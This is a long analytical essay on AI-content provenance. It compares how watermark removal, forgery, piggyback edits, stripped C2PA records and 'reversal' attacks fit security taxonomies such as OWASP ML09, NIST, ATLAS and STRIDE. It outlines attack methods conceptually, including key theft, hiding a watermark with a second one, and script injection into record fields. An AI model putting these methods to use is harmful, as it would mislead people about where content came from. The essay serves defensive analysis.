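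A reader who has lost the watermark needs other evidence of where the picture came from, such as a signed record or a match in the provider's database. The photographer needs evidence that the mark on the picture does not show where it came from. The provider can look up the picture that the forger copied and close the account that requested it. If somebody has extracted the pattern, the provider can also replace the key, though a new key would not restore a mark that someone has removed.

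Removal and forgery could reasonably share an entry. Both target the same detector, an extracted key makes either one easier, and a second watermark can erase one claim while adding another. A top-ten list could also hardly spare three places for these attacks. A single entry would still need separate tests and controls for removal and forgery, with key extraction listed as a route to both. It would also need a test for piggyback edits, because the reversed flood warning passes any test that checks only for the watermark's presence.

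## Provenance as a property of the whole verification chain

Readers of the reversed flood warning take its watermark as proof of more than it can show. Another view of output integrity starts from this mistake and aims to protect the conclusion the verifier draws. The system has failed if people come away with a false idea of where a photograph came from, even if the photograph has an intact signed record and a detectable watermark.

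A conclusion about a picture's origin depends on many steps. A camera or image generator makes the picture, a program signs a record of its origin, and websites copy the file. A checking tool then reads whatever evidence is left, and a screen shows the result to someone who has to interpret it.

C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. An attacker can change the evidence of that history, or lead people to draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence, but cannot change the history itself. For example, if a camera took a picture in March, no edit to the file can make it a picture from May.

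### Recording origins and detecting AI content

NIST divides the technical methods into provenance data tracking and synthetic content detection. Tracking records the origin and history of content in a watermark or metadata, and it works for cameras as well as image generators. Detection is the later search, by software or trained people, for such a record or for other traces of AI. The two overlap because a hidden watermark is only useful once a detector finds it.

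NIST's survey treats watermark removal and forgery as security problems. Its list of desirable properties includes resistance to malicious users trying to remove a mark, tamper with its information or insert a forged one. But NIST's taxonomy of attacks has no entry for any of these attacks, so the agency's documents are inconsistent about whether they count as security threats.

NIST's 2024 evidence is strongest for images. Researchers had proved that attackers can remove any watermark that keeps an image close to an unmarked original. The proof doesn't cover watermarks built into the generation process, but attackers had removed one of these, Tree-Ring, when they had enough access to its detector or a large collection of marked images. Forgery reduced detectors' performance by about 5% to 20%, depending on the watermark. There was much less research on sound and video.

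If people often find an AI watermark on pictures that no AI made, they may start to ignore it even when it is correct. NIST suggests that signing the information in a watermark could make forgery harder. The watermark would need room for a signature, and the signature would have to depend on the picture, or a forger could copy the watermark to another picture.

Content can mislead people even when the evidence of its provenance is perfect. NIST gives the example of legitimate content taken out of context. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood will deceive people if somebody posts it during a storm in 2026 and nobody checks the date in its record.

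### How a C2PA record works

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded hospital with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera first writes several assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when it was taken. One of them contains a cryptographic hash of the picture. C2PA calls this a hard binding because it ties the record to that exact version of the picture.

The camera then creates a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with a private key. If anyone later changes an assertion, its hash will no longer match the one in the signed claim. The camera adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder of the key, and it can add a time-stamp from an outside service. The complete record, which C2PA calls a manifest or a Content Credential, is usually stored inside the picture file.

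If a newspaper crops the picture, its editing program writes a new record and includes the camera's record as the history of an "ingredient". Only the new record has a hash that matches the cropped picture. The new record also contains a hash of the camera's record, so nobody can replace the earlier history without the verifier detecting it.

To check the picture, the verifier's software finds the newest record and checks its signature with the public key in the certificate. It confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, then computes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record. If every step succeeds, nobody has changed the picture or the record since the signing.

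A photographer may want to remove the location before publishing, to protect the people in the picture. C2PA allows this, but the hash of the deleted location assertion stays in the claim. An attacker could hash every plausible location until one matched. C2PA therefore requires each assertion to include a salt, a random value of 16 or 32 bytes, which makes this guessing impractical.

A valid C2PA record may reveal little about the photographer, because the specification has concentrated since version 2.0 on the software or device that signs the record. A photographer can still add an identity assertion, but C2PA no longer defines how to express one, so the assertion's reliability depends on the identity system the photographer used.

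### Recovering a lost record

A signed record doesn't help once a social network has deleted it from the file, so C2PA also allows soft bindings, which use a watermark or a perceptual fingerprint to find a stored copy of the record. The watermark might contain an identifier that the checking tool looks up in a database.

The tool can then compare the picture's hash with the one in the recovered record. If the social network only deleted the record, the hashes match and the tool can verify the picture as if the record had never gone missing. If the network also compressed the picture, the hashes differ even though the picture looks the same. The tool can then establish only that the picture resembles one with a record, so it can't rule out that somebody changed the number on the river gauge.

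Soft bindings also create a new way to attack the system. An attacker may be able to craft a picture whose fingerprint matches the hospital photograph's. Depending on which records the database holds, a search could then return the photographer's record for the attacker's picture, or the attacker's record for the photographer's picture.

### The threats C2PA lists

C2PA publishes its threat model as *Security Considerations*. These are the main threats to the evidence itself and to the way people see it:

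| Threat | What the attacker needs | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Stripping the whole record | A copy of the file | No record |
| Removing part of a record, or copying it to another picture | A copy of the file | An invalid record |
| Signing a false statement | Access to a legitimate signing tool | A valid record |
| Using a stolen key | The private key | A valid record, until news of the theft reaches the verifier |
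| Matching another picture's soft binding | A crafted picture and, usually, a way to add records to the database | A valid record for the wrong picture |
| Misleading display | A signed record with deceptive text, code or images | A valid record, shown misleadingly |

C2PA classes the stripping of provenance metadata as a loss of availability, because the verifier can no longer reach the evidence. A threat model can therefore classify a photograph stripped by a social network in the same way, whether or not the network meant harm. C2PA acknowledges that its signatures don't protect against complete removal, and recommends databases of provenance records to reduce the damage.

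Several of these attacks leave the verifier with a valid record. A camera maker may intend its cameras to sign only facts they can measure, but an attacker might get a camera to sign an extra statement about who took the picture. An attacker who can open the camera might insert a fake image between the lens and the processor. The simplest method is to photograph a high-definition television. The camera then signs a truthful record of the light that came through its lens, and people assume it was pointed at a real event.

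A thief with a signing key can attach false records to any number of pictures, but only in the name of the key's owner. Revoking the key tells verifiers to stop trusting it. This can also invalidate genuine records if several users share the key, although trusted time-stamps can limit revocation to some of its signatures. If the key's certificate cannot be revoked, C2PA may have to remove the authority behind it from the trust list, which invalidates every record that depends on that authority, including genuine records signed with other people's keys.

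Misleading display again raises the problem that OWASP calls improper output handling. An attacker can put a script into a text field of a record and have the record signed. If the checking page does not encode the field, the script can replace the real result with a false one, even though the signature is valid. The signature is also valid when an attacker uses a thumbnail that contains a padlock or the words "Verified by", or spells a trusted name with lookalike letters from another alphabet.

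*Security Considerations* dates from version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, which has since reached version 2.3. C2PA calls the document a work in progress and does not estimate how likely each attack is. The document's statement that C2PA sets no requirements for issuing signing keys is out of date, because C2PA launched a programme in 2025 that certifies products and governs how authorities issue and revoke certificates.

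### Attacks that reverse the verdict

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. The study calls them sociotechnical because they exploit both the technology and how people understand and trust authenticity checks.

An attacker could discredit the photograph of the flooded hospital without forging, stealing or removing any watermark or signed record. They open the photograph in an AI editing tool and erase a traffic cone. The tool adds a watermark and signs an accurate record that AI modified part of the picture. A checking page that reads only the watermark may report "AI-generated or modified", and people conclude that the flood never happened.

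Young and colleagues recommend that the checking page show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area. A reader who sees that the edit removed only the cone can still believe that the flood happened. This works only if the record survives and the reader looks at it, but social networks often show only a short label. Young and colleagues therefore ask platforms to let users download the full record.

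The reverse attack gives a generated picture the provenance record of a photograph. The attacker removes the picture's original record and watermark, then uses a stolen certificate to sign a statement that a camera took it. The verifier accepts the picture unless somebody has reported the theft and updated the trust list. Even a faultless signature check therefore does not help on the day of the attack, when a false picture of a disaster may do the most harm.

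An attacker can also change only the date in a picture's unsigned metadata, so that an old flood looks current or a current one looks old. For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend that verification tools ignore unsigned metadata. They warn that California's AI Transparency Act may instead lead large platforms to display it, because the act requires them to show provenance data that complies with widely adopted specifications, and some of those specifications cover unsigned metadata.

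A reversal attack can work without changing the target's file. The attacker can give the real hospital photograph to an image generator and ask for a similar picture. A detector correctly identifies the new picture as synthetic, and the attacker presents this result as evidence against the original. Young and colleagues conclude that the only trustworthy defence is a digital signature that the photographer added to the original before the dispute.

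### Certain answers and frequent silence

Young and colleagues also worked out when a checking tool can give a confident result. They assumed that Microsoft generated and signed the content in a secure data centre and linked the signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint in its databases. They allowed three results for the record and five each for the watermark and the fingerprint, and identified 60 combinations that could follow from attacks or errors.

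Only 20 of the 60 combinations gave high confidence. In each, either the file contained a valid record with a matching hash, or the watermark led to a stored record with a matching hash. A fingerprint alone was never enough, because different pictures can have the same one. In one other combination, the tool could not distinguish a forged watermark from a database timeout.

Some combinations are much more common than others, so the 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable evidence until more cameras and programs support C2PA. Because both reliable routes need an exact hash match, neither works after a website compresses a picture without signing a new record. The study analysed possible outcomes and did not test how people interpret the results. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in a conclusion that puts C2PA records at the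 centre.

The researchers suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping weaker evidence for investigators. This would prevent some reversal attacks, since a watermark on an edited photograph would no longer produce a public verdict by itself. But the checking tool would often have nothing to report. If people get used to signed pictures, they may distrust unsigned ones, including a genuine recording, made on an old phone, of a human rights abuse. Young and colleagues recognise this danger and say tools may later need to explain that they cannot establish a picture's origin.

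Detectors that look for traces of AI could help with some content that has no provenance signal. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors might be about 95% accurate for known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. But they point out that people trust a good detector more, so the few fakes it misses do more damage.

How far a provenance record can be trusted also depends on where it is signed. The owner of an ordinary PC can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the record. Hardware can stop an attacker from copying the signing key, but does little to stop another program from using the key. Phones are easier to secure because they can check whether the signing program is running unmodified. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification lets a certificate reflect the security of the device, but Young and colleagues found no guidance on how to show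 this to readers. Two pictures could both appear as "verified" even if one record was signed in a guarded data centre and the other on a PC an attacker controls.

The study covers images, audio and video, but mostly leaves out text. C2PA records can be used for text only in formats such as PDF and Office documents.

### Valid evidence that contradicts itself

A signed record and a watermark can each pass verification and still contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues call this an "Integrity Clash" in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, a publicly available model, and watermarked them with Meta's Pixel Seal.

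Each watermarked picture had two signed versions. One carried an honest record stating that an AI model had created the picture. The other carried a misleading record that described it as an edit made in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the source-type field. Both records were valid, because the C2PA specification does not require signers to disclose that AI generated a picture.

Nemecek and colleagues submitted one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest record, but presented it as human-edited, without mentioning AI, when it carried the misleading one. In both cases, the only warning was that the site did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had issued the certificate themselves. The site did not check for a watermark.

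To find such contradictions, the researchers proposed an audit that reads both signals and compares them. They sorted the possible results into four states and split the one with both signals in two, depending on whether the record discloses AI:

| State | Signed record | AI watermark | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent zone | None | Not found | 500 |
| Fragile provenance | None | Found | 500 |
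| Authenticated content | Valid | Not found | None |
| Dual signal: verified synthetic | Valid, discloses AI | Found | 500 |
| Dual signal: authenticated fake | Valid, does not disclose AI | Found | 2,000 |

The 2,000 "authenticated fakes" consisted of 500 unchanged pictures and three altered versions of each. The alterations were compression, a 10% crop and a simulated screenshot. The audit classified all 3,500 images correctly.

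The experiment's design partly guaranteed this success, because the researchers chose the record and the watermark for every picture, and the audit's rules repeat the definitions of the states. The detector could still read the watermark after ordinary processing, which was the part the design did not guarantee. It had to read at least 75% of the watermark's 256 bits correctly, and its worst result after any alteration was 90.2%.

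An accidental false alarm is also very unlikely. If each bit behaves like a coin toss, an unmarked picture should match about 128 of the 256 bits, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold of 192 is eight standard deviations above the average. Nemecek and colleagues cite their lowest score for an unmarked picture, 41.0%, as evidence against false alarms. The highest score would be more relevant, but all 500 unmarked pictures were classified correctly, which supports the same conclusion.

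In a deliberate attack, Bulychev and colleagues hid Pixel Seal's mark from its detector in almost every picture by adding a second watermark. If an attacker did this before signing the misleading record, the audit would classify nearly all the pictures as "authenticated content", the state that the experiment did not test. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that a lost watermark may be more dangerous than a contradiction, because the audit would have nothing to detect.

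The experiment also included no real photographs. Suppose a forger imprints an AI watermark on a photographer's picture of a real flood and signs the result with a record that does not mention AI. The audit would call this picture an "authenticated fake". A contradiction between the watermark and the signed record does not show which one is wrong, but the audit always resolves it in favour of the watermark. A newsroom would do better to treat the result as a reason to investigate.

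Nemecek and colleagues tested only one watermark, and only on images. They tried the public checking site but not social networks' moderation systems, which may use other evidence. Their claim that the audit needs only existing verifiers and detectors holds for a single known watermark, but NIST points out that users may need a separate detector for each AI developer, and some developers keep theirs private.

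The researchers also suggest that signing programs check for an existing watermark before issuing a record. This would catch a mistake by an editor who didn't know that a picture was synthetic, but it would do less against an attacker who controls the signing program.

### Sorting harms by the trust they damage

*Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026) offers a taxonomy that makes room for damaged evidence. Its title refers to the liability that an organisation builds up when it uses AI content without keeping proof of its origin. The taxonomy describes each harm by the attacker's intent, the route of attack, the type of content, the technique and the "trust layer" affected. There are four trust layers:

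| Trust layer | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Is the content real? | Deepfakes |
| Provenance | Where did it come from? | Stripped metadata, stolen private keys |
| Integrity | Has anyone altered it? | Partial manipulation, altered archives |
| Accountability | Who is responsible? | Anonymous content, spoofed signatures |

Watermark removal is listed among the techniques under "evasion", which here means bypassing any control, whereas NIST's attack taxonomy uses the word for misleading a model. An analyst can use the separate trust layer to record what the removal destroyed, usually evidence of provenance. A paraphrased essay and a photograph stripped of its provenance evidence can then be placed in the same trust layer, even though only the essay's author had to defeat a detector.

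The layers overlap. If a thief uses a stolen key to sign a false record, the theft belongs under provenance and the spoofed signature under accountability. The taxonomy also defines authenticity in two ways, in the table as whether content is real and in a later passage as whether it comes from its claimed source. A film studio's openly labelled deepfake meets only the second definition. The examples don't include watermark forgery, so an analyst would have to decide whether it mainly damages authenticity, provenance or accountability.

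### Article 50(2) and the marking code

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to create some of this evidence. They must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form so that others can detect that AI made or manipulated them. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Young and colleagues, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

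The law requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it sets no detection rate and does not list the changes a mark must survive. The requirement takes into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art, so it can be stricter for an image watermark than for a mark in a short text.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives providers a more detailed way to comply. Independent experts wrote it, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The code is voluntary and adds no obligations to the Act, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated* (2026), expects it to become an important reference for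 demonstrating compliance. The Commission said that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess whether the code was adequate. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years.

The law firm PLMJ describes the code's main methods as signed, time-stamped metadata and a hidden watermark that is difficult to remove. Providers can also use fingerprints, which suit sound and pictures, or logs of what a system has generated, which suit text. Neither is sufficient alone. If many providers combine metadata with watermarks, more files will carry two signals that verifiers can compare, and verifiers will find more contradictions.

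Resistance to removal is therefore part of the European standard, but as a quality of the mark rather than as protection against a cyberattack. Article 15(5) of the Act separately covers attacks on high-risk systems. A provider whose watermark disappears after ordinary compression might breach Article 50(2) even without an attack. A third party who deliberately removes a good watermark does not breach that article, because the duty falls on the provider. Chinese rules, as Young and colleagues describe them, go further and prohibit organisations and individuals from deleting, altering or concealing the labels on AI content.

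It is less clear whether Article 50(2) covers forgery. A regulator could use the word "reliable" to require protection against forgery, since a mark that anyone can copy onto a real photograph is hardly reliable. But a provider could read the duty as covering only its own output, which does not include someone else's photograph.

The European code also covers visible labels. Article 50(4) requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to label them, and the code offers an optional EU icon for this. Young and colleagues warn that visible marks are easy to remove or forge, and that people who take them at face value may not consult stronger evidence. For example, somebody could paste the icon onto the photograph of the flooded hospital without altering a signature or a watermark.

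## How seven cases are classified, and where the categories fail

Pasting an EU icon onto a genuine photograph misleads readers without breaking any software, so a security team might not know which entry in a risk list covers it. Seven other cases, most based on earlier examples, show where six ways of classifying attacks have a suitable category and where they lack one.

In the table, a fit is direct if an entry's wording describes both what somebody did and what went wrong. It is stretched if the reader has to change the meaning of a term or add an assumption, and absent if no entry comes close to describing the case. The ML09 column covers a single entry, while most other columns cover whole documents. The watermark research column uses the categories removal, forgery and piggyback edits, and the column for OWASP's language model list uses the 2025 and 2026 editions.

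| Case | ML09:2023 | NIST attack taxonomy | ATLAS | OWASP language model list | Watermark research | C2PA threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered diagnosis: an intruder changes it before the clinician sees it | Direct | Absent | Absent | Stretched (misinformation) | Absent | Stretched (invalid record) |
| Paraphrased essay: the user rewords it until the watermark is gone | Stretched | Stretched (evasion) | Stretched (evasion) | Absent | Direct (removal) | Absent |
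| Forged mark: a forger adds a provider's watermark to an image the provider never made | Absent | Stretched (evasion) | Stretched (evasion) | Absent | Direct (forgery) | Stretched (soft binding) |
| Reversed warning: somebody changes a few words, and the marked text now says the opposite | Stretched | Absent | Absent | Stretched (misinformation) | Direct (piggyback edit) | Stretched (invalid record) |
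| Stripped photograph: a social network deletes the signed record without malice | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Direct (loss of availability) |
| Silent record: an AI image has a valid record that omits its AI origin | Absent | Absent | Stretched (deepfakes) | Absent | Absent | Stretched (false statement) |
| Retouched photograph: a light edit gets a real picture flagged as synthetic | Absent | Stretched (evasion) | Stretched (evasion) | Absent | Stretched (forgery) | Stretched (misleading display) |

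ML09, the NIST taxonomy, ATLAS and the language model list account for 28 of the 42 results. Only one of the 28 is a direct fit, and 16 are absent. A reader who accepts that a watermark detector is itself a model under attack could upgrade the six results for evasion, but these four lists would still have no direct fit for the reversed warning, the stripped photograph or the silent record.

No column has a direct fit for the silent record or the retouched photograph. In both cases, every signature and watermark is genuine.

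### Altered words

The altered diagnosis clearly falls under ML09, since OWASP uses it as an example of an output integrity attack. Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to conventional cybersecurity. Their discussion of output handling covers attacks that make the model produce something unexpected, but the hospital's model gave the right answer.

ATLAS has no entry for the altered diagnosis because the attack falls outside its scope. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes ATLAS as a catalogue of techniques specific to data, models and the behaviour of AI agents. MITRE covers attacks on company systems, from the first break-in to the final damage, in a separate catalogue called ATT&CK. The review recommends combining the two in security exercises, and a hospital that did so could trace the intruder's route with ATT&CK.

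OWASP's misinformation entry covers incorrect information that could influence a person, which describes what the clinician receives. But applying it here requires assuming that the hospital uses a language model and overlooking that the model's output was correct. C2PA's threat model applies only if the hospital issues the diagnosis as a signed file, such as a PDF, because changing the diagnosis would then make the record invalid.

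In the reversed flood warning, somebody also changed a few words of a correct output, but ML09 fits this case less well. OWASP defines the attack by its effect on the model's behaviour or on "the system it is used in". Here, a stranger changed a copy in a residents' chat group, which is a system only in a very loose sense. ML09 would fit directly if an intruder had changed the words on the way to the news site.

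The reversed warning isn't evasion, because the detector correctly finds the provider's watermark. The ATLAS entry on manipulated links and citations is closer, since it covers the parts of an answer that make people trust it. However, the attacker in that entry works through prompts, and the stranger never used the model.

### Changed verdicts

Paraphrasing the essay, forging the watermark and retouching the photograph all change a detector's output. All three resemble evasion, but each differs from it in some way.

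Evasion usually involves a small change to the input, and whether a paraphrase counts as small depends on how one measures the change. Vassilev and colleagues note that misleading text inputs have to respect the meaning of the original, and they treat the distance between two prompts with the same meaning as zero, even when one uses ASCII art. By that measure, a faithful paraphrase is a very small change. Paraphrasing still fits their evasion category imperfectly, because the category is about machine learning models and many text detectors only count words.

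NIST's category of misuse enablement is not a better fit for the essay. It covers users who bypass the owner's restrictions, but by restrictions Vassilev and colleagues mean defences that affect what the model will write, such as safety training and the developer's hidden instructions. A watermark is not a defence of this kind because it doesn't block any content.

MISP, a project for sharing threat information, reproduces an ATLAS entry in which the attacker builds a replica of the target model, uses it to craft misleading data and then evades the original. An attacker who trained a substitute watermark detector would follow these steps closely. Most students would attempt something simpler, such as using a paraphrasing program, which skips most of the steps.

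ML09's wording partly fits the essay, because the student modifies a model's output. It doesn't fit the forged mark, because the forger may start with an ordinary photograph that no model produced. OWASP's first entry, ML01, would fit the forger better, because it covers anyone who "deliberately alters input data to mislead the model", and the photograph is an input to the detector. C2PA's threat model covers a forged watermark only if the mark contains an identifier that leads the checking tool to someone else's stored record.

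The retouched photograph closely matches NIST's description of evasion. Erasing the traffic cone is a small change, and people still recognise the same flooded hospital, but the verdict switches from real to synthetic. The case would fit directly if the checking page used a classifier that looked for traces of AI and the edit fooled it. Here, however, the editing tool added a genuine watermark, which the detector correctly found.

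For the same reason, the retouched photograph is not quite a forgery. The provider's own tool applied the mark, but to a picture that the provider mostly did not generate. *Attack on AWS Bedrock's Titan*, by the AI security company HiddenLayer, reports that Amazon's image generator watermarks the entire image even when the user has only altered an existing one, so the mark also covers areas that no AI has touched. C2PA's entry on misleading display also partly fits, since readers see a valid record in a misleading form, but that entry concerns records with deceptive content, and the record here is accurate.

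### Missing and incomplete records

The stripped photograph has no attacker, so most of the lists don't cover it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that happen "outside the context of adversarial use". According to its introduction, OWASP's machine learning list also covers scenarios without an adversary, such as poor security hygiene in the way a team builds and runs its models. But a social network's image processing is not part of the provider's workflow, and ML09 itself begins with an attacker's aim.

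*Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* only partly covers this accident. It lists metadata stripping among attacks on platforms and pipelines, so an analyst could record what the network did. Its intent category of misinformation covers unintentional false or misleading content, but the stripped photograph is still true, so the analyst would have no suitable label for the intent.

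How the silent record is classified depends on its exact wording. Nemecek and colleagues describe their misleading record as one that asserts human authorship. If the signer makes that claim about an AI image, the record directly fits C2PA's threat of signing a false statement. If the record just omits the AI origin, every statement in it may be true, so it fits that threat only loosely.

ATLAS's entry on deepfakes covers making an image that appears authentic, and a signed record does help an image appear authentic. But the entry describes how somebody produces the image, and a record that omits the image's AI origin would be just as misleading if somebody else had made the image. Watermark research has no category for this case because nobody has altered the watermark, which may be the only remaining sign that the image came from AI.

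### Evidence as the thing under attack

One test for these cases is whether restoring the original content stops the harm. If the hospital restores the original diagnosis in time, the patient gets the right treatment. Restoring the pixels of the stripped photograph does not stop the harm, because the picture may already look exactly as it did when the camera took it, and what the reader has lost is the evidence of its origin.

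C2PA treats this evidence as something to protect, so its threat model fits the stripped photograph directly. It defines provenance as an understanding of an asset's history "as represented by the provenance data". Deleting that data damages the understanding even if the picture is intact. OWASP and NIST start from a model, its data and the software around it. The essay's missing watermark has no obvious place in their taxonomies, because the model is working normally and the essay still makes sense.

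A list could add evidence to the assets it already covers, but the reversed warning shows why evidence shouldn't replace content. The stranger's edit harms residents because the advice is wrong, and the surviving watermark makes the false advice more believable. A team that protected only the evidence would miss the edit because the watermark is still intact.

### Attackers with permission

OWASP attributes output integrity attacks partly to weak authentication and authorisation. In the hospital case, stronger controls might have kept the intruder out. They would not stop the student who paraphrases an essay, because the student has a valid account and permission to copy the text.

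NIST's taxonomy has the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities for attackers of generative AI: control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of documents the model reads, and control of the model itself. The student needs none of these once the essay is on their computer. If a friend wrote the prompt, the student may never have used the model.

The signer of the silent record also has permission, because they use a signing tool as intended. *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* recommends combining cryptographic checks with rules about who may sign and under what circumstances. A newspaper could enforce such rules for its staff, but it would have more trouble with a stranger's record unless it accepted records only from signers whose rules it knew.

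Calling the student an attacker is also a problem because many people rewrite generated text to improve it, and the watermark may disappear as a side effect. If a list defined watermark removal only by its result, every thorough edit would count as a security incident. If it required an intention to deceive, a teacher would have to prove that the student had one. A better definition would describe removal as a risk to anyone who relies on the watermark and leave the question of blame to others.

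### Acts outside the operator's systems

Most of the controls OWASP recommends for ML09 work only if the operator can observe or protect the place where the output changes. The provider of the flood summary cannot log edits in a chat group, encrypt a screenshot or install a software update on a stranger's phone. The social network strips photographs on its own servers, which are also outside the operator's control.

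The provider may still see part of an attack. A forger who uses the provider's public detector to choose each word sends hundreds of queries, so the provider can limit the queries or investigate the account. Reversing an existing warning by editing three words requires no queries. The attack's location therefore explains the reversed warning better than it explains forgery in general.

That explanation is also incomplete, because C2PA's threat model covers acts on other people's servers. C2PA expects files to travel between cameras, editing programs and websites, so it has to consider what each of them might do. A list's compilers can include such threats if they have something useful to recommend, as C2PA does with its databases for recovering lost records.

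### Permitted edits

A definition of tampering also has to allow for legitimate editing. Cropping a photograph, shortening a summary and correcting a spelling mistake all change a model's output, often with permission that a verifier cannot check.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it was permitted. Deleting two letters to change "unsafe" to "safe" may put somebody in danger, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact.

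*Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* offers a better definition of integrity, based on whether content has changed since its creation and whether anyone has documented the changes. Under this definition, a newspaper that crops a photograph and signs a new record preserves integrity, while a stranger who reverses a warning does not. But the retouched photograph also passes, because the AI editing tool accurately documents the traffic cone's removal.

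### Victims outside the system

The photographer whose picture is falsely labeled is not a customer of the AI provider or of the company that runs the detector. The two companies may not notice the mistake, and neither loses much if it does nothing. The same is true of residents who believe the reversed warning.

This is only a partial explanation, because OWASP's example of the altered diagnosis ends with the possible deaths of patients, who are also outsiders to the software. The hospital differs in that it is responsible for its patients and controls the records that might harm them. A list can include harm to outsiders when an operator can prevent that harm.

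*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) sides more firmly with the photographer, arguing that watermarking must never label human content as AI-generated. No statistical detector could meet this standard if read literally, because any threshold produces some false alarms, but a very low limit on them is a reasonable aim. A laboratory that tested the detector only on untouched photographs would miss the retouched one, which does contain a watermark. The test would have to include human pictures with minor AI edits and judge the wording on the checking page as well as the detector's score.

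### Lists written for operators

Defenders of the lists can reply that OWASP and NIST write for people who build and run AI systems and need threats they can act on. A provider can't stop a student from paraphrasing. This is a good reason to leave the stripped photograph out of a top ten. It also explains why the altered diagnosis fits a category directly, since the hospital can sign the result and check the signature before the clinician opens the record.

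The reply is weaker for the essay and the forged mark, because whoever runs a watermark detector is also an operator, and removal and forgery are ordinary ways their own system might fail. A school that buys a detector wants to know that paraphrasing defeats it, and a newsroom wants to know that a forged mark could make it reject a genuine photograph. Both can act on the warning, for instance by refusing to treat the detector's result as proof.

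For the reversed warning, the provider can revise its promise and state that a watermark shows that a model generated much of the text but doesn't confirm every word. The owner of the checking page can likewise stop describing a retouched photograph as synthetic. Operators control these design decisions, even though they don't control the edits.

The silent record is a harder case because the audit that Nemecek and colleagues propose would expose the contradiction only if the checking page could read that provider's watermark. Otherwise, the operator has no reason to investigate, since the signature is valid and the record is plausible.

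### What STRIDE adds

STRIDE has included spoofing and repudiation for years, so some security engineers may say the problem is already solved. It does better than ML09, NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS or the language model list, and three of the seven cases fit it directly. The altered diagnosis and the reversed warning are both tampering. The forged mark is spoofing, since the detector accepts an image as the provider's.

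The paraphrased essay is a weaker match for repudiation. The student can deny having used a model, and the teacher has lost some of the evidence against that denial. But an ordinary text watermark identifies the model, not the person who asked for the essay, so it never proved what this student did. The stripped photograph could count as denial of service because the verifier can no longer reach the record, although the checking software still runs normally.

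STRIDE has no category for the silent record. The signer uses their own name, nobody changes the record afterwards, and the signature prevents the signer from denying it later. Authentication, integrity and non-repudiation all hold, but the reader still draws a false conclusion. STRIDE has no category for the retouched photograph either. Repudiation means denying one's own action, but here the public denies that a flood happened.

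Even the three direct fits depend on how much the team includes in its data-flow diagram. If the diagram stops at the provider's server, the team will not ask whether somebody could reverse a warning in a chat group or forge a mark on another person's computer. The team also has to draw the public copy, the detector and the reader, because it can use STRIDE to find good questions about the elements in the diagram but not to find missing elements.

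### Published crosswalks

A crosswalk matches the entries in one list to those in another. No published crosswalk appears to map watermark removal, forgery and piggyback edits to the lists compared here. Several documents map related material, and their omissions differ from those in the table.

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) matches its own categories of attack to both NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. For example, it pairs model extraction with NISTAML.031. It also names five attacks that ATLAS does not show:

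- attribute inference, which reveals a sensitive detail about somebody in the training data
- property inference, which reveals facts about the training data as a whole
- prompt stealing
- adversarial fine-tuning
- Rowhammer, which corrupts data in memory chips.

None of the five is an attack on a watermark. The table shows three different gaps in ATLAS: the altered diagnosis, the reversed warning and the stripped photograph. The crosswalk probably missed these cases because it started from attacks on models, and none of them is an attack on a model.

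In a report on its own competing framework, Cisco (2025) criticises ATLAS more generally for incomplete coverage of content safety and of attacks that combine text, images or other media, and for relying on documented attacks rather than anticipating new ones. Reliance on documented attacks does not explain the missing watermark attacks, because researchers have documented many and ATLAS accepts techniques that have worked only in research. Limited attention to published content is a more plausible explanation. Many of the additions that MITRE ATLAS announced in October 2025 concern AI agents, such as techniques for stealing passwords from an agent's configuration or using its tools to extract data.

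FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes ML09 on the *OWASP ML Security Top 10* page of its AI governance framework. The page also lists the entries on data poisoning, the supply chain and transfer learning, but omits ML05, the only one of the ten that recommends watermarks. That selection suits a bank worried about altered fraud scores, but the page doesn't link ML09 to a particular threat, so it doesn't help classify the forged mark or the paraphrased essay.

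*Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* comes closest to mapping provenance, though it maps defences. It links C2PA signatures to "Message Hardening", a group in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques that also includes the records mail servers use to check where an email came from. This treats a C2PA signature mainly as protection against tampering during delivery, which would help with the altered diagnosis and, if the text were in a signed file, the reversed warning. But in the table, C2PA directly fits only the loss of the record itself, which the signature does not protect against.

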